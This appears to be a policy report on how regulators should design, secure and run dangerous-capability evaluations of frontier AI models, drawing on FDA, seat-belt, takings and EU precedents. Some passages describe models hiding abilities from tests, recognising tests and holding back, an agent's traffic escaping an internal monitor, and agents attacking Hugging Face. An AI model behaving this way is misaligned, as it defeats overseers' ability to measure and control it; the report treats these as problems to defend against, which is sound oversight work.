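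While Amarin was working on ANCHOR and its application, researchers reported results from large trials of other drugs that also improved patients' blood fats. Adding those drugs to statins had not clearly reduced heart attacks and strokes, and the FDA began to doubt that lower triglycerides would help Amarin's patients. In October 2013 an advisory committee voted 9 to 2 against approval on the existing evidence. Later that month the FDA rescinded the agreement, citing a substantial scientific issue.

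Amarin appealed within the agency but failed to restore the agreement or win approval for the wider use. The agency issued its last refusal in September 2014. In a separate lawsuit about free speech, a federal judge ruled in August 2015 that the company could make truthful statements to doctors about the unapproved use, but did not reinstate the agreement. In 2019, Vascepa won approval to reduce heart attacks and strokes in certain patients, after a trial of about 8,000 people had measured those outcomes directly.

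That later success does not show that the FDA was wrong in 2013, because the question then was whether a fall in triglycerides was sufficient evidence. The agency probably had good scientific reasons. But Amarin had kept its side of the agreement, and the FDA ended it because of evidence from other companies' drugs. In AI, this could happen more often and faster. If researchers showed that one company's model had hidden its abilities from a standard test, regulators would have reason to doubt that test for every other model.

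An AI protocol therefore needs a narrower version of this exception. It could require the regulator to show that the new evidence applies to the model in question, and leave the decision to someone outside the team that signed the agreement. If the developer has to run a new test, the regulator could put it at the front of the queue. A delay of a few weeks would still be expensive, but it would be much shorter than the six years Amarin waited.

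### Fair notice

American courts also limit regulators who leave a test vague. In *United States v. Chrysler*, which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 1998, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration wanted a recall of about 91,000 cars because their seat-belt anchorages had failed a government test. In the test, a machine pulls on a hip-shaped block held in place by the belt. The agency's testers had put the block against the back of the seat, but the cars had passed when Chrysler put it further forward.

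The safety standard did not make clear where the block should go. The court held that Chrysler had not had fair notice of the agency's placement, so the government could not force the recall. It asked whether a company acting in good faith could have identified the requirement with "ascertainable certainty" from the regulations and the agency's other public statements. The court required fair notice even though a recall is not a fine, because a recall also costs a company a great deal of money. The agency could still write a clearer test for future cars.

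Applying this standard to AI would require a detailed protocol. In the hospital-network test, which has a limit of one success in ten attempts, the developer might record 7 successes in 100 attempts using ordinary command-line tools. The regulator's evaluators could add a commercial program that scans for security holes and record 15. If the protocol did not mention such programs, a court that followed *Chrysler* might well side with the developer, even if real attackers would use one. The protocol would have to list the permitted tools by name and be just as exact about its other scoring rules.

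A regulator could put some of the protocol's detail in a testing manual, which is easier to update than a statute. It could also notify developers of the standard privately. The US government's cyber benchmark is classified, which causes little difficulty while participation is voluntary. If Congress attached penalties to it, developers could argue that they had no notice of the standard, and the government might have to brief developers' security-cleared staff on the method.

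*Chrysler* binds American federal agencies, not the European Commission. EU law has a comparable principle of legal certainty, which requires rules to be clear enough for people to know their obligations. A developer fined for failing to use "state of the art" methods would probably invoke this principle. Its argument would be strongest if the Commission relied on a technique published only weeks before the test, and weakest if the developer had ignored one that every competitor already used.

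Fair notice allows a regulator to investigate with any test it likes, as long as it does not punish a company for failing a requirement the company could not have known about. This helps with the Code's open-ended testing, which nobody can describe fully in advance. If an evaluator finds an unexpected ability, the regulator can write a specific test for it, show the developer the method, and base any decision on the result of that test.

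### Why a published test can stop working

Full publication would satisfy the court in *Chrysler*, but an AI developer can train its model on the published questions and change little except the answers to them. The pull test for seat-belt anchorages does not have this problem, because a car maker that designs its anchorages to pass the test ends up with stronger anchorages.

The usual worry about benchmarks is that developers will raise a model's score by training it on the test. In a test for dangerous abilities, developers have an incentive to lower the score, because a low score means fewer duties. A developer could train its model to fail or refuse the published tasks while leaving the underlying ability intact. Suppose a regulator publishes 500 requests for help with a cyberattack. After extra training, the model refuses all 500, but it still answers 40% of them when a user rephrases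 them. The official result would be perfect, but the regulator would learn almost nothing from it about the risk.

This can also happen by accident. Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, which may include published tests. Test writers sometimes add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the test and remove it from their training data. In the Code, the European Commission lists respect for canary strings only as an example of how to show that results are sound. A model trained on text about a test may also recognise the test later and behave differently.

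China's national standard suggests that developers build a bank of questions that provoke unsafe answers, use it to improve the model, and then test the model again. This is a sensible way to make a model safer. The standard describes the question bank for the formal assessment separately, but its main requirements do not forbid a company from using the same questions in both. A high score might then show only that the model had learned those questions.

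Keeping the whole test secret would prevent this, but it would deny developers fair notice. It would also make it easier for a regulator to change the test after seeing a result, and harder for anyone to find mistakes in the test.

### Giving notice without giving away the answers

The most promising compromise is to publish the method and hold back the individual questions or tasks. Pupils sitting school examinations, for example, get the syllabus, past papers and marking rules, but not this year's questions. An AI regulator could publish the type of task, the level of difficulty, the scoring rules, the threshold and a set of practice tasks. Developers could then run a realistic trial of their own, and courts could judge the regulator against what it had published.

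The hidden items have to match the published description, or they become a secret standard. The regulator can check this by running several older models on both the practice set and the hidden set. If those models score about the same on each, the sets are probably of similar difficulty. If a new model then succeeds at 2% of the practice tasks but 14% of the hidden ones, it was very likely trained on the practice set.

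Test tasks are hard to keep secret because evaluators often send them to a model that runs on the developer's servers. Developers that sign the Code promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external evaluators' test runs without express permission. But an outsider would struggle to verify that promise, so the regulator should assume that some tasks leak each time it uses them.

A sealed commitment deals with the other danger, that a regulator will quietly change a secret test. Before testing begins, the regulator puts the test items, scoring rules and threshold in a file and publishes the file's hash, a short string of characters calculated from its contents. Changing even one word of the file would produce a different hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the contents. The regulator adds random text to the file before calculating the hash, so that outsiders cannot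 confirm a guess about the contents. After the test, it shows the file to the developer or an independent reviewer, who recalculates the hash and checks that it matches the published one.

This proves that the test stayed the same, but not that it was fair. A dishonest regulator could also seal an easy test and a hard one, and later open whichever suited it. The rules should therefore allow only one commitment for each evaluation. If test items are dangerous, such as questions about making a pathogen, the reviewer would need a security clearance. The Code also mentions "proxy evaluations for classified materials", in which evaluators replace secret tasks with less sensitive ones.

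Regulators can also rotate the items, retiring a set after a few uses and perhaps publishing it as practice material. China's standards already call for updating question banks at least once a month. Rotation makes it hard to keep the threshold constant. If an older model succeeds at 8% of the old tasks and 12% of the new ones, the new set is easier, and a new model that scores 11% on it might have fallen below a 10% threshold on the old set. Evaluators can correct for this by running the same older models on each new set. Good tasks also take time to write, and specialists may need weeks to build a realistic network to attack.

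El Filali and Bedar also say tests need replacing because models outgrow them. They cite a benchmark designer's advice that a new test is already obsolete if the best model scores 80% at launch. That advice suits tests that rank models. But a regulator with a threshold of one success in ten mainly needs to know whether a model is above or below it, so its test can remain useful long after the best models have mastered it. The test would need harder tasks if the law set a further threshold for more dangerous abilities.

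Capability tests should probably use public methods and hidden items by default, with a sealed commitment for each evaluation. Rotating test items matters most for safeguard tests, because a developer can easily train a model to refuse particular requests.

### Who may change the protocol

The regimes differ as much in how they change a test as in how they write one.

| | Who drafts it | Who can change it | Effect on a test already under way |
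|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's framework under the EU Code | The developer | The developer, which must inform the AI Office | The Code sets no freeze |
| China's national standard | A committee that includes companies | The state standards bodies | Not clear from the main requirements |
| FDA protocol agreement | The drug company | Both sides together, or the FDA alone for a substantial scientific issue | No change outside those two cases |

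Companies have a strong position in all of these procedures. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud were among the organisations that drafted China's 2025 standard. Their engineers know what is practical, and a standard written without them might be unworkable. But a company has far more reason to object to a test that is too hard than to one that is too easy. In the FDA's procedure, the drug company and the agency settle the protocol without patients. An AI regulator should also let independent researchers and outside evaluators propose changes and object to them, at least where the method is public.

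The other concern is how quickly rules can be written and updated. China took about twenty months to go from its 2024 technical document to a national standard in force. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates that could take effect immediately in "very rare and exceptional cases". AI can change a lot in two years, but changing a rule every month would give people little notice.

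A protocol can ease this tension by setting different rules for changing different parts. The regulator could replace hidden test items at any time, provided the new ones matched the published description. To change the tools, scoring or threshold, it would publish a draft with reasons, take objections for perhaps 30 days and answer the main ones in writing. The new version would be mandatory only for evaluations that had not yet begun. A developer partway through its tests could choose to switch to the new version, but it could not combine parts of the two.

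Emergencies would need a faster procedure. If someone found a way to elicit model abilities that the existing test missed, the regulator could require the new method at once, including for tests in progress. It would have to put the evidence in writing, as the FDA must, and the change could lapse after six months unless the regulator adopted it through the ordinary procedure. Without that limit, a regulator in a hurry could avoid the ordinary procedure by calling every change an emergency.

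## What the developer must provide

Once the regulator has settled the test, the developer must supply what an evaluator needs to run it. EU law covers this in the most detail. Its duties for developers begin with a notice while the model is still in development and can extend to the servers on which the model runs.

### Notice and documents

Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Article 52 of the AI Act gives them at most two weeks to do so. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, so they can give notice early, which should allow the regulator time to find evaluators and build test tasks.

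The developer must also keep technical documentation on the model. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can demand this documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance, but must specify what it wants, why, and by when. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must also give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market. The law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the report covers the systemic risks the developer found, its analysis of them, and the steps it took to reduce them.

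*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the specific information evaluators need into four kinds: training data, the set-up of the released product, internal test results and safeguards. The system prompt, for instance, contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. If those instructions are to refuse questions about pathogens, evaluators can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have answered.

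A developer's internal results help evaluators notice what they have missed. In one evaluation, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own. Such a statement reveals little confidential information, but METR had to take OpenAI's word for it. With the full internal report and transcripts, an evaluator could check the claim.

### Levels of access to the model

A developer can give an evaluator different levels of access to a model, and each level lets the evaluator answer a different question. The categories in the table come from Charnock and colleagues' scheme, except for the last row.

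| What the evaluator gets | Question it helps to answer | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling through an interface: sending requests and reading the answers | What will the model do for an ordinary user? | Black-box |
| A version without refusals or filters | Can the model do the task at all? | Black-box |
| Visible reasoning: the text a model writes while working towards an answer | Did it fail for lack of skill, or hold back? | Black-box |
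| Output probabilities: how likely the model was to choose each piece of text | How often would it give a rare answer? | Grey-box |
| Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | What could a customer or a thief train it to do? | Grey-box |
| The weights, or full use of them: reading and changing the model's internal calculations | Does it have abilities that no request brings out? | White-box |
| The hosting infrastructure | Do the filters and monitoring work on the developer's live systems? | None |

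Suppose a model fails 100 times to break into the simulated hospital network. An evaluator with ordinary customer access may not know whether the model lacked the skill, refused to try or was blocked by a filter. Testing a version without refusals and filters largely rules out the last two explanations. The model's written reasoning might then show that it recognised the exercise as a test and stopped trying, although written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

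Output probabilities help evaluators measure rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. With the probabilities, the evaluator can estimate that rate from a single request. This works less well for long tasks, which a model can complete in countless ways.

Charnock and colleagues recommend deeper access for riskier releases. For a minor update or a low-risk model, they consider black-box access enough, provided it includes an unfiltered version of the model and its visible reasoning. For a model much more capable than the last, they would add fine-tuning and output probabilities. They suggest white-box access for the largest jumps in ability, especially when the decision to release depends on the result.

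The researchers believe these levels match the Code's standards of "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. But the Code specifies only "appropriate" access, so a developer could dispute the match. Developers have also given evaluators less time than the Code's twenty business days. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers found no company that had given anyone more than twenty days.

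The evidence for white-box access comes from models whose weights anyone can download. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator appeared to have tried it on a closed model. White-box access would probably reveal more about closed models too, but how much more is uncertain.

### The structured dialogue

Before requesting access, the AI Office may start a structured dialogue with the developer about internal testing, safeguards and other ways of reducing systemic risk. A developer cannot insist on having this dialogue first. The Act does not appear to set a specific penalty for declining to take part, but the Office can put the same questions in a formal request, which the developer must answer.

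A developer has good reason to accept, because it can explain which versions of the model still exist and how long it would take to build a missing interface. If the developer never made a version without refusals, for example, the Office could ask for fine-tuning access instead of setting a deadline the developer can't meet.

The Commission normally has five years to fine a developer for a breach, and an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period.

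### Article 2, paragraph by paragraph

Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules on access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers began.

Paragraph 1 requires the Commission to describe the access it wants in a formal decision, including the technical means, the components, the conditions and the time limit. The decision may also set minimum requirements for latency (how quickly the model responds) and throughput (how much text it can process in a given time). Throughput can determine whether a test is possible. For example, an evaluator might plan 500 attempts at the hospital network, each using 3 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads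 and writes. The test would take almost 21 days of continuous running at a customer's limit of 50,000 tokens a minute, but only 25 hours at a million tokens a minute.

Under paragraph 2, the Commission may ask for an interface, internal access, source code, weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model. It may also ask for every level of access the developer gives its own employees, and more. A company therefore could not refuse to provide the weights solely because none of its staff can copy them.

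The main limit is that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". If the Commission only wants to know whether the public product refuses to help with weapons, it would struggle to justify demanding the model's weights. It would have a much better case if it suspected the model was hiding an ability.

The same paragraph forbids "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". These presumably include an automatic system that suspends the evaluator's account for asking about cyberattacks, and terms of service that prohibit such questions. The word "materially" allows ordinary precautions, such as a second login code or a supervised room.

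**Paragraph 3** lets the Commission require the developer to switch off logging that could track the Commission's use of the model. Logs could reveal the test tasks and which risk the Commission suspects. But security teams rely on logs to notice a stolen password or an attempt to copy the weights. The Commission can have logging disabled only "to the extent necessary" to protect the evaluation. A sensible arrangement would therefore log who connected and how much data left the system, but not the requests and answers. The evaluator should keep its own full record in case the developer later disputes the result.

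Paragraph 4 requires the developer to provide access "without undue delay" and within the time limit. A developer that has fifteen days but could be ready in three should not wait until the fifteenth. Under Article 13, it can ask for an extension before the deadline passes, but it must give reasons. The Commission will consider whether the delay would harm the investigation.

### Truthful answers and fines

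Developers can be fined for withholding access to a model, as well as for ignoring an information request or giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. Negligence is enough, so a developer can be fined for a careless answer. It also remains responsible for what its lawyers submit.

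The Act sets the same maximum fine for withholding access as for breaking its other rules on these models, so a developer that expected a disastrous test result might decide that refusing was no more expensive than cooperating. A binding protocol could remove this incentive by treating a refusal without good reason as a failed test.

A developer could also mislead the evaluator, for instance by giving it access to a weaker model than the one it plans to release. To guard against this, the protocol could require a hash of the weights under test, which an inspector could later compare with a hash of the weights on the developer's live servers. If the developer compresses the model to make it cheaper to run, the hashes will differ even though nobody has cheated, so the evaluator would also need to repeat some tasks on the released version. Employees may know about a deception that no outside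 check would catch, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Full access to a model does not show evaluators how the developer uses it day to day. They may also need to see the company's monitoring systems, read its incident records and talk to its engineers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts at this.

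In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Changing one setting made the system misidentify an agent's traffic, which could then escape monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

Evaluators who work in the developer's office still need access to the model. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, went to OpenAI in July and August, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. They planned two days on site but needed six. They used AI to help analyse about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, at a cost of roughly $400,000. However, they could not send requests to the model involved, which even remote evaluators can normally do.

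The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators be present continuously and examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and whether models behave as their developers intend. They point out that American nuclear plants and slaughterhouses already have federal inspectors on site. The two pilots suggest that embedded work is feasible and can find real faults. The pilots were too short to show whether a permanent team would find more than one that visits every few months, but this is plausible because companies change their systems quickly.

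The researchers want both sides to agree on the terms before the work begins:

- **Access:** Evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar risk work, and a procedure for requesting more. If the developer refuses a request, it gives its reasons.
- **Security:** The terms cover company laptops, activity logs and what evaluators may take off site, including their notes.
- **Legal protection:** The developer promises not to sue over good-faith testing within the agreed scope. The agreement also preserves whistleblowing rights and settles what happens if a court demands the evaluators' records.
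- **Independence:** Evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and keep editorial control of their findings.

A binding protocol should not include an exit clause that lets a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish, because the developer could leave as soon as the evaluators found something serious. Such a clause might persuade a nervous company to volunteer for evaluation, but a binding protocol doesn't rely on volunteers.

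The Commission probably could not impose an arrangement like this today. Article 92 and the implementing regulation cover access to the model, its code and its infrastructure, but do not mention interviewing staff, attending meetings or reading internal messages. The Commission can send written questions, but these are a poor substitute for talking to the engineer who built the monitoring system. The Commission says its January workshop will cover whether embedded evaluators should receive advance notice of new training methods, and how they could widen an assessment already under way.

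### The developer's legitimate interests

Deep access can expose trade secrets even if nobody copies a file. Charnock and colleagues note that researchers have used output probabilities to work out details of a model's internal design. An evaluator who works with several developers may also carry ideas from one to another without meaning to. Evaluators have a duty of confidentiality, but a developer can reasonably want practical protection as well.

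The security of the weights is a public concern too, since a thief could remove the model's safeguards. Most white-box tests require the evaluator to run calculations on the weights but not to own a copy, so the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and offer the tests through a restricted interface or in a secure room. Giving the regulator its own copy would create another target for thieves, usually for little benefit. The version without refusals needs similar care, because anyone who steals an evaluator's password could use it. Accounts that expire after the test reduce that risk.

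Access also takes staff time. Engineers have to set up accounts, explain internal tools and fix whatever breaks, often while preparing a launch. A single contact person and a standard contract would help, particularly at smaller companies.

The launch schedule is harder to protect, because the developer may still be changing the model while the evaluators test it. Evaluators could run the full test on a nearly finished version and a shorter test on the final version. The developer would have to disclose any changes made in between, and a large change would require more than the shorter test.

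Developers also worry about lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. An AI company might fear that its own candid documents will end up in court. That fear is a reason to agree on how evaluators handle records, but not to withhold bad news from them. The other interests also mostly call for safer or faster access, and seldom justify refusing it.

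### When compelled disclosure becomes a taking

The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court applied this rule to trade secrets. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on health, safety and environmental data, which it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell its pesticides. It objected when the law allowed the agency to use the data to judge competitors' applications and to disclose some of it to the public.

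The Court held that Monsanto's trade secrets were property. Whether the government had taken them depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data.

| Date of submission | What the law said at the time | Could later use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No guarantee of confidentiality | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The agency would protect data that the company marked as trade secrets | Yes, if the agency broke that guarantee and the company did not receive adequate compensation |
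| After 30 September 1978 | The law set out how the agency could use and disclose the data | No; the company accepted these terms in exchange for permission to sell |

Under this reasoning, Congress could require access to a model as a condition of its release, as long as the law stated in advance who would see the developer's secrets and what they could do with them. The government would have a hard time defending itself if it promised confidentiality and then gave the training method to a rival. Demanding access to a model already on sale would also be harder to justify as an exchange, because the developer would get no new permission in return.

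Later cases narrow the government's options. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government could not make growers give up part of their crop as a condition of selling raisins, because selling raisins was not a special benefit. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous products. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court rejected a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette makers' ingredient lists, even though the law was meant to protect health.

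A developer would say its model is more like raisins than a pesticide, and the government would say the opposite. The government seems to have the better argument for requiring test results about dangerous abilities, especially if only the regulator sees them. Its argument is much weaker for publishing a technique that only makes training cheaper.

The *Monsanto* decision also held that a company generally cannot block a lawful taking if it can sue for compensation afterwards. That remedy is of little use to an AI developer, because compensation cannot restore the secrecy of leaked information.

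These cases do not bind the European Commission, which has its own rules on business secrets. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, it can require a company to mark its secrets, justify each claim of secrecy and supply a version with the secrets removed. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

### Checklist for a submission

No law yet requires everything on this checklist, which combines EU duties with the researchers' recommendations and the safeguards discussed above. Under Article 14 of the implementing regulation, documents sent digitally also need a qualified electronic signature, and the Commission treats a file that contains malware as not received. A developer whose test transcripts include a working virus written by its model should therefore agree on a safe format before sending them.

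- The model's name, training compute, planned release date and method of release
- Each version that the evaluator will test, with a hash of its weights and a list of differences from the version customers will get
- The technical documentation and, for companies that signed the Code, the Safety and Security Model Report
- The system prompt, tools and filter settings of the planned product
- Internal test results, including unfavourable ones, with the methods and number of attempts
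- The dangerous topics that the training data covers, and those that the developer filtered out
- Working accounts for every level of access the evaluator needs, with the guaranteed throughput and the start and end dates
- Any remaining restrictions or logging, with the reason for each
- A contact person, and an engineer who can fix technical faults during the test
- Trade secrets clearly marked, with a second copy that leaves them out
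- A statement, signed by someone with authority to represent the company, that the information is correct and complete apart from any gaps it lists

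## What regulators and evaluators must guarantee

A developer that hands over its model's weights, its internal test results and a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests has to trust whoever receives them. The evaluator could leak a trade secret, favour a rival, misread a result or lose control of the model during the test. The regulator has to guard against all of these risks, and how it does so depends partly on who it chooses as the evaluator.

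### Who runs the tests

Representative Gottheimer wants the government to evaluate frontier models. On 17 November he said that private testers can help developers but cannot replace a government review, because they lack the capacity and security clearances, according to MeriTalk. His American AI Security Act would give the job to the NSA. He is right about clearances for at least some tests. An evaluator who has never seen classified intelligence on how foreign hackers attack power grids may write an unrealistic test without realising it. Government staff also have no client to please, and they can compare models from every company.

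Clearances are easier to fix than capacity, since governments already clear the staff of private defence contractors. Capacity is a problem for the state too. At the same event, Gottheimer urged Congress to give the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, the staff and money it needs. Senate appropriators have proposed more than $60 million to fill its critical positions. Gottheimer's bill would have the NSA run the tests, and the NSA would have to recruit from much the same pool of people as CISA, many of whom could earn far more at an AI company. If a staff shortage delayed a review past its deadline, the bill would let the developer go ahead anyway. The NSA also has its own conflict of interest, because it breaks into foreign networks and might prefer to keep quiet about a new ability that would help it do so.

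The European Commission can appoint outside experts instead of keeping every specialist on its permanent staff. It could hire a virologist for one evaluation and a network specialist for the next. They would work for the Commission, not the developer. But it is hard to find experts who know frontier models well and have no ties to the companies that make them.

A government could also license private organisations and require developers to hire them, as the FRONTIER Act would for very large developers. Private firms can pay market salaries, grow faster than a government agency and stay with a company all year, while the regulator supervises a few such firms rather than every model. No American state has such a scheme yet. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) calls the third-party audits in Illinois the closest state parallel to the verifiers in a federal bill, and says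 Virginia has only ordered a feasibility study. The Illinois law requires a yearly audit of compliance with its own rules, according to Charnock and colleagues, so the auditor apparently does not have to test a model.

Developers are well placed to test their own models because they already have the weights, the computing power and the engineers who built the system. They can test a new version every night without sharing secrets outside the company. But they also lose money if a model fails. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, lists this conflict of interest among the main problems in deciding who should develop evaluations. The paper adds that the distinction between developing an evaluation and conducting one is sometimes unclear.

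Developers and outside evaluators can share the work of testing. European car approval lets a manufacturer run certain tests in its own laboratory while an approved technical service supervises. An AI developer could similarly run the regulator's hidden tasks on its own servers with an outside evaluator present. The developer would do most routine testing, outside evaluators would run or supervise the tests that affect a release, and government staff with security clearance would handle anything that depends on secret intelligence. This division would use scarce experts where a biased result would do the most damage.

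### Independence under the EU regulation

Article 3 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 lists what the Commission must take into account when it judges an expert's independence:

- whether the expert shares owners, governance, managers, staff or resources with a developer
- whether the expert has carried out evaluations for the Commission before
- any contracts over at least the previous 12 months between the expert and the developer under evaluation, or any other developer

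Each expert must also declare their interests and remain independent throughout the appointment. The developer can object to a named expert. The Commission may end the appointment if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the developer clearly proves that the expert does not qualify.

The Commission has to take a recent contract into account, but the contract does not automatically disqualify anyone. An automatic ban would probably leave very few people to appoint. METR, for example, worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026, and most private evaluators who have studied unreleased models did so under an agreement with a developer.

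Contracts with other developers count because they can also create a conflict of interest. Suppose an evaluator finishes a job for one company in February, and in November the Commission wants it to test a rival's model. The evaluator has no stake in the rival, but it may hope for more work from its old client, which would benefit if the rival did badly. The Commission could still appoint it, perhaps alongside a second expert without such ties.

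The rules are much less thorough about what experts do afterwards. Article 3 sets no waiting period, so an expert could deliver a favourable report and join the developer a week later. The same regulation is stricter with the developer's own outside lawyers and technical advisers. If they see confidential documents in a case, they must tell the Commission about any job they take with a company in the same market until three years after the investigation ends. The Commission could at least apply the same rule to its evaluators. For evaluators who work inside a company, Charnock and colleagues go further and suggest contractual cooling-off periods. A long period might put off specialists who expect to work in the industry again, so six months or a year seems more realistic than three years.

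Article 4 gives the Commission three ways to choose experts. It can publish a call for applicants and keep the successful ones on a standing list, then pick from that list later without another selection procedure. It can appoint members of its scientific panel directly. It can also buy the work through ordinary public procurement.

The standing list is probably the best of these options for urgent cases, though the European Commission could pick whichever expert it expects to agree with it. Drawing names at random from those with the right skills would prevent that. The panel is also quick to use, and the Commission chooses its members through a public call and objective criteria. But the panel can raise the formal alert that leads to an evaluation, and Article 4 does not stop a member who argued for the alert from then testing whether it was justified. The Commission should choose someone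 else in that situation.

Evaluators who stay inside one company for months may gradually lose their independence as they come to see its staff as colleagues. Charnock and colleagues suggest that off-site staff from the same evaluation organisation periodically review the findings. American nuclear regulators station at least two inspectors at each plant, which makes it harder for one friendly inspector to overlook a fault.

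### Licensing private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, which the U.S. House of Representatives received in July, would license private bodies as "independent verification organizations". An applicant would send the Under Secretary of Commerce a plan that covers its methods and benchmarks, how it will keep them up to date and prescribe corrections, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks would advise on these decisions.

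The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence after finding any of the following:

- The plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The verifier departed from its plan so far that it could not do its job properly.
- A material change compromised its independence.
- Models that it verified did not have their catastrophic risks under acceptable control.
- New technology had made its methods obsolete.
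- It had failed to meet its other duties under the bill.

If a model it verified turns out to be unsafe, a verifier can keep its licence by showing that it reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report bad news, but also a reason to report too much. A nervous verifier might recommend forty corrections in every report, so that one of them covers whatever later goes wrong, and the developer would struggle to tell which three were important. The regulator could reduce this problem by requiring verifiers to rank their recommendations.

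Revoking a licence may also be difficult in practice. Only a handful of companies are likely to count as very large developers, so there may be only two or three verifiers. If one loses its licence, its clients have to find another with enough staff to take them on. The bill partly provides for a shortage. Its assessment duty begins no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier with the capacity to take on a client, and the Government Accountability Office would report each year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and their independence. But if no suitable organisation applied for a licence, the duty would never begin.

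The July text bars states from imposing their own auditing duties on AI developers, so it would probably also override the Illinois audit rule. Trahan's redraft would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise.

### Who pays the evaluator

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers hire their own verifiers and presumably pay them. For the separate yearly audit of large developers, the bill forbids the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other and bans any payment that depends on the result. It does not repeat these rules for licensed verifiers, so the Under Secretary would have to include them in the regulations on conflicts of interest.

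Even a fixed fee does not make a verifier independent. Suppose a verifier gets 60% of its income from one client. It knows that a harsh report could send that client to a competitor next year and force it to dismiss half its staff. This can affect how it words its findings, even if nobody offers a bribe.

There is good evidence from pollution auditing that changing who chooses and pays the auditor can help. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people re-check some of their readings. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and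 their factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the payment method may account for only part of the improvement. Measuring smoke is also simpler than testing a model, but auditors in both fields face the same conflict of interest when the companies they audit choose and pay them.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays the evaluator | Quick to set up and costs the public nothing | The evaluator goes easy on the developer to keep the contract |
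| Developers pay into a fund and the regulator assigns the evaluator | The evaluator cannot lose a client by reporting a fault | The regulator assigns someone with the wrong skills |
| The government pays from its own budget | No money comes from the industry | Legislators cut the budget |
| Charities pay | Neither the developer nor the government controls the money | The donor loses interest or has its own agenda |

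A fund that pays assigned evaluators looks like the best arrangement for tests that affect a release. The FRONTIER Act already makes large developers pay fees to cover the cost of registering them, and Congress could add a fee for evaluations. When the European Commission hires experts through procurement, it pays them from the EU budget. This avoids the problem of developers paying their own evaluators in the Commission's evaluations, but not in those that developers commission under the Code of Practice.

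### Showing that evaluators are competent

The AI Office is developing a way to score the evaluators whom developers hire. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations on 15 July and published its conclusions in October, in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The scores would cover qualifications and independence. Evaluators should have expertise in the risk they assess and skill in testing models, and should be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts broadly welcomed the proposal but asked for clarifications and suggested criteria for financial and management independence. The Office says its current views may change.

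Evaluators need expertise in both the subject being tested and model testing. A virologist who has never tested a model may take a refusal as proof that the model knows nothing, while a machine-learning engineer may be impressed by laboratory instructions that a virologist would recognise as useless. One person seldom has both skills, so it makes more sense to score the team as a whole. Charnock and colleagues expect that some assessments will need several organisations. The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier hire specialist subcontractors, who would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. The verifier would remain responsible for the whole report.

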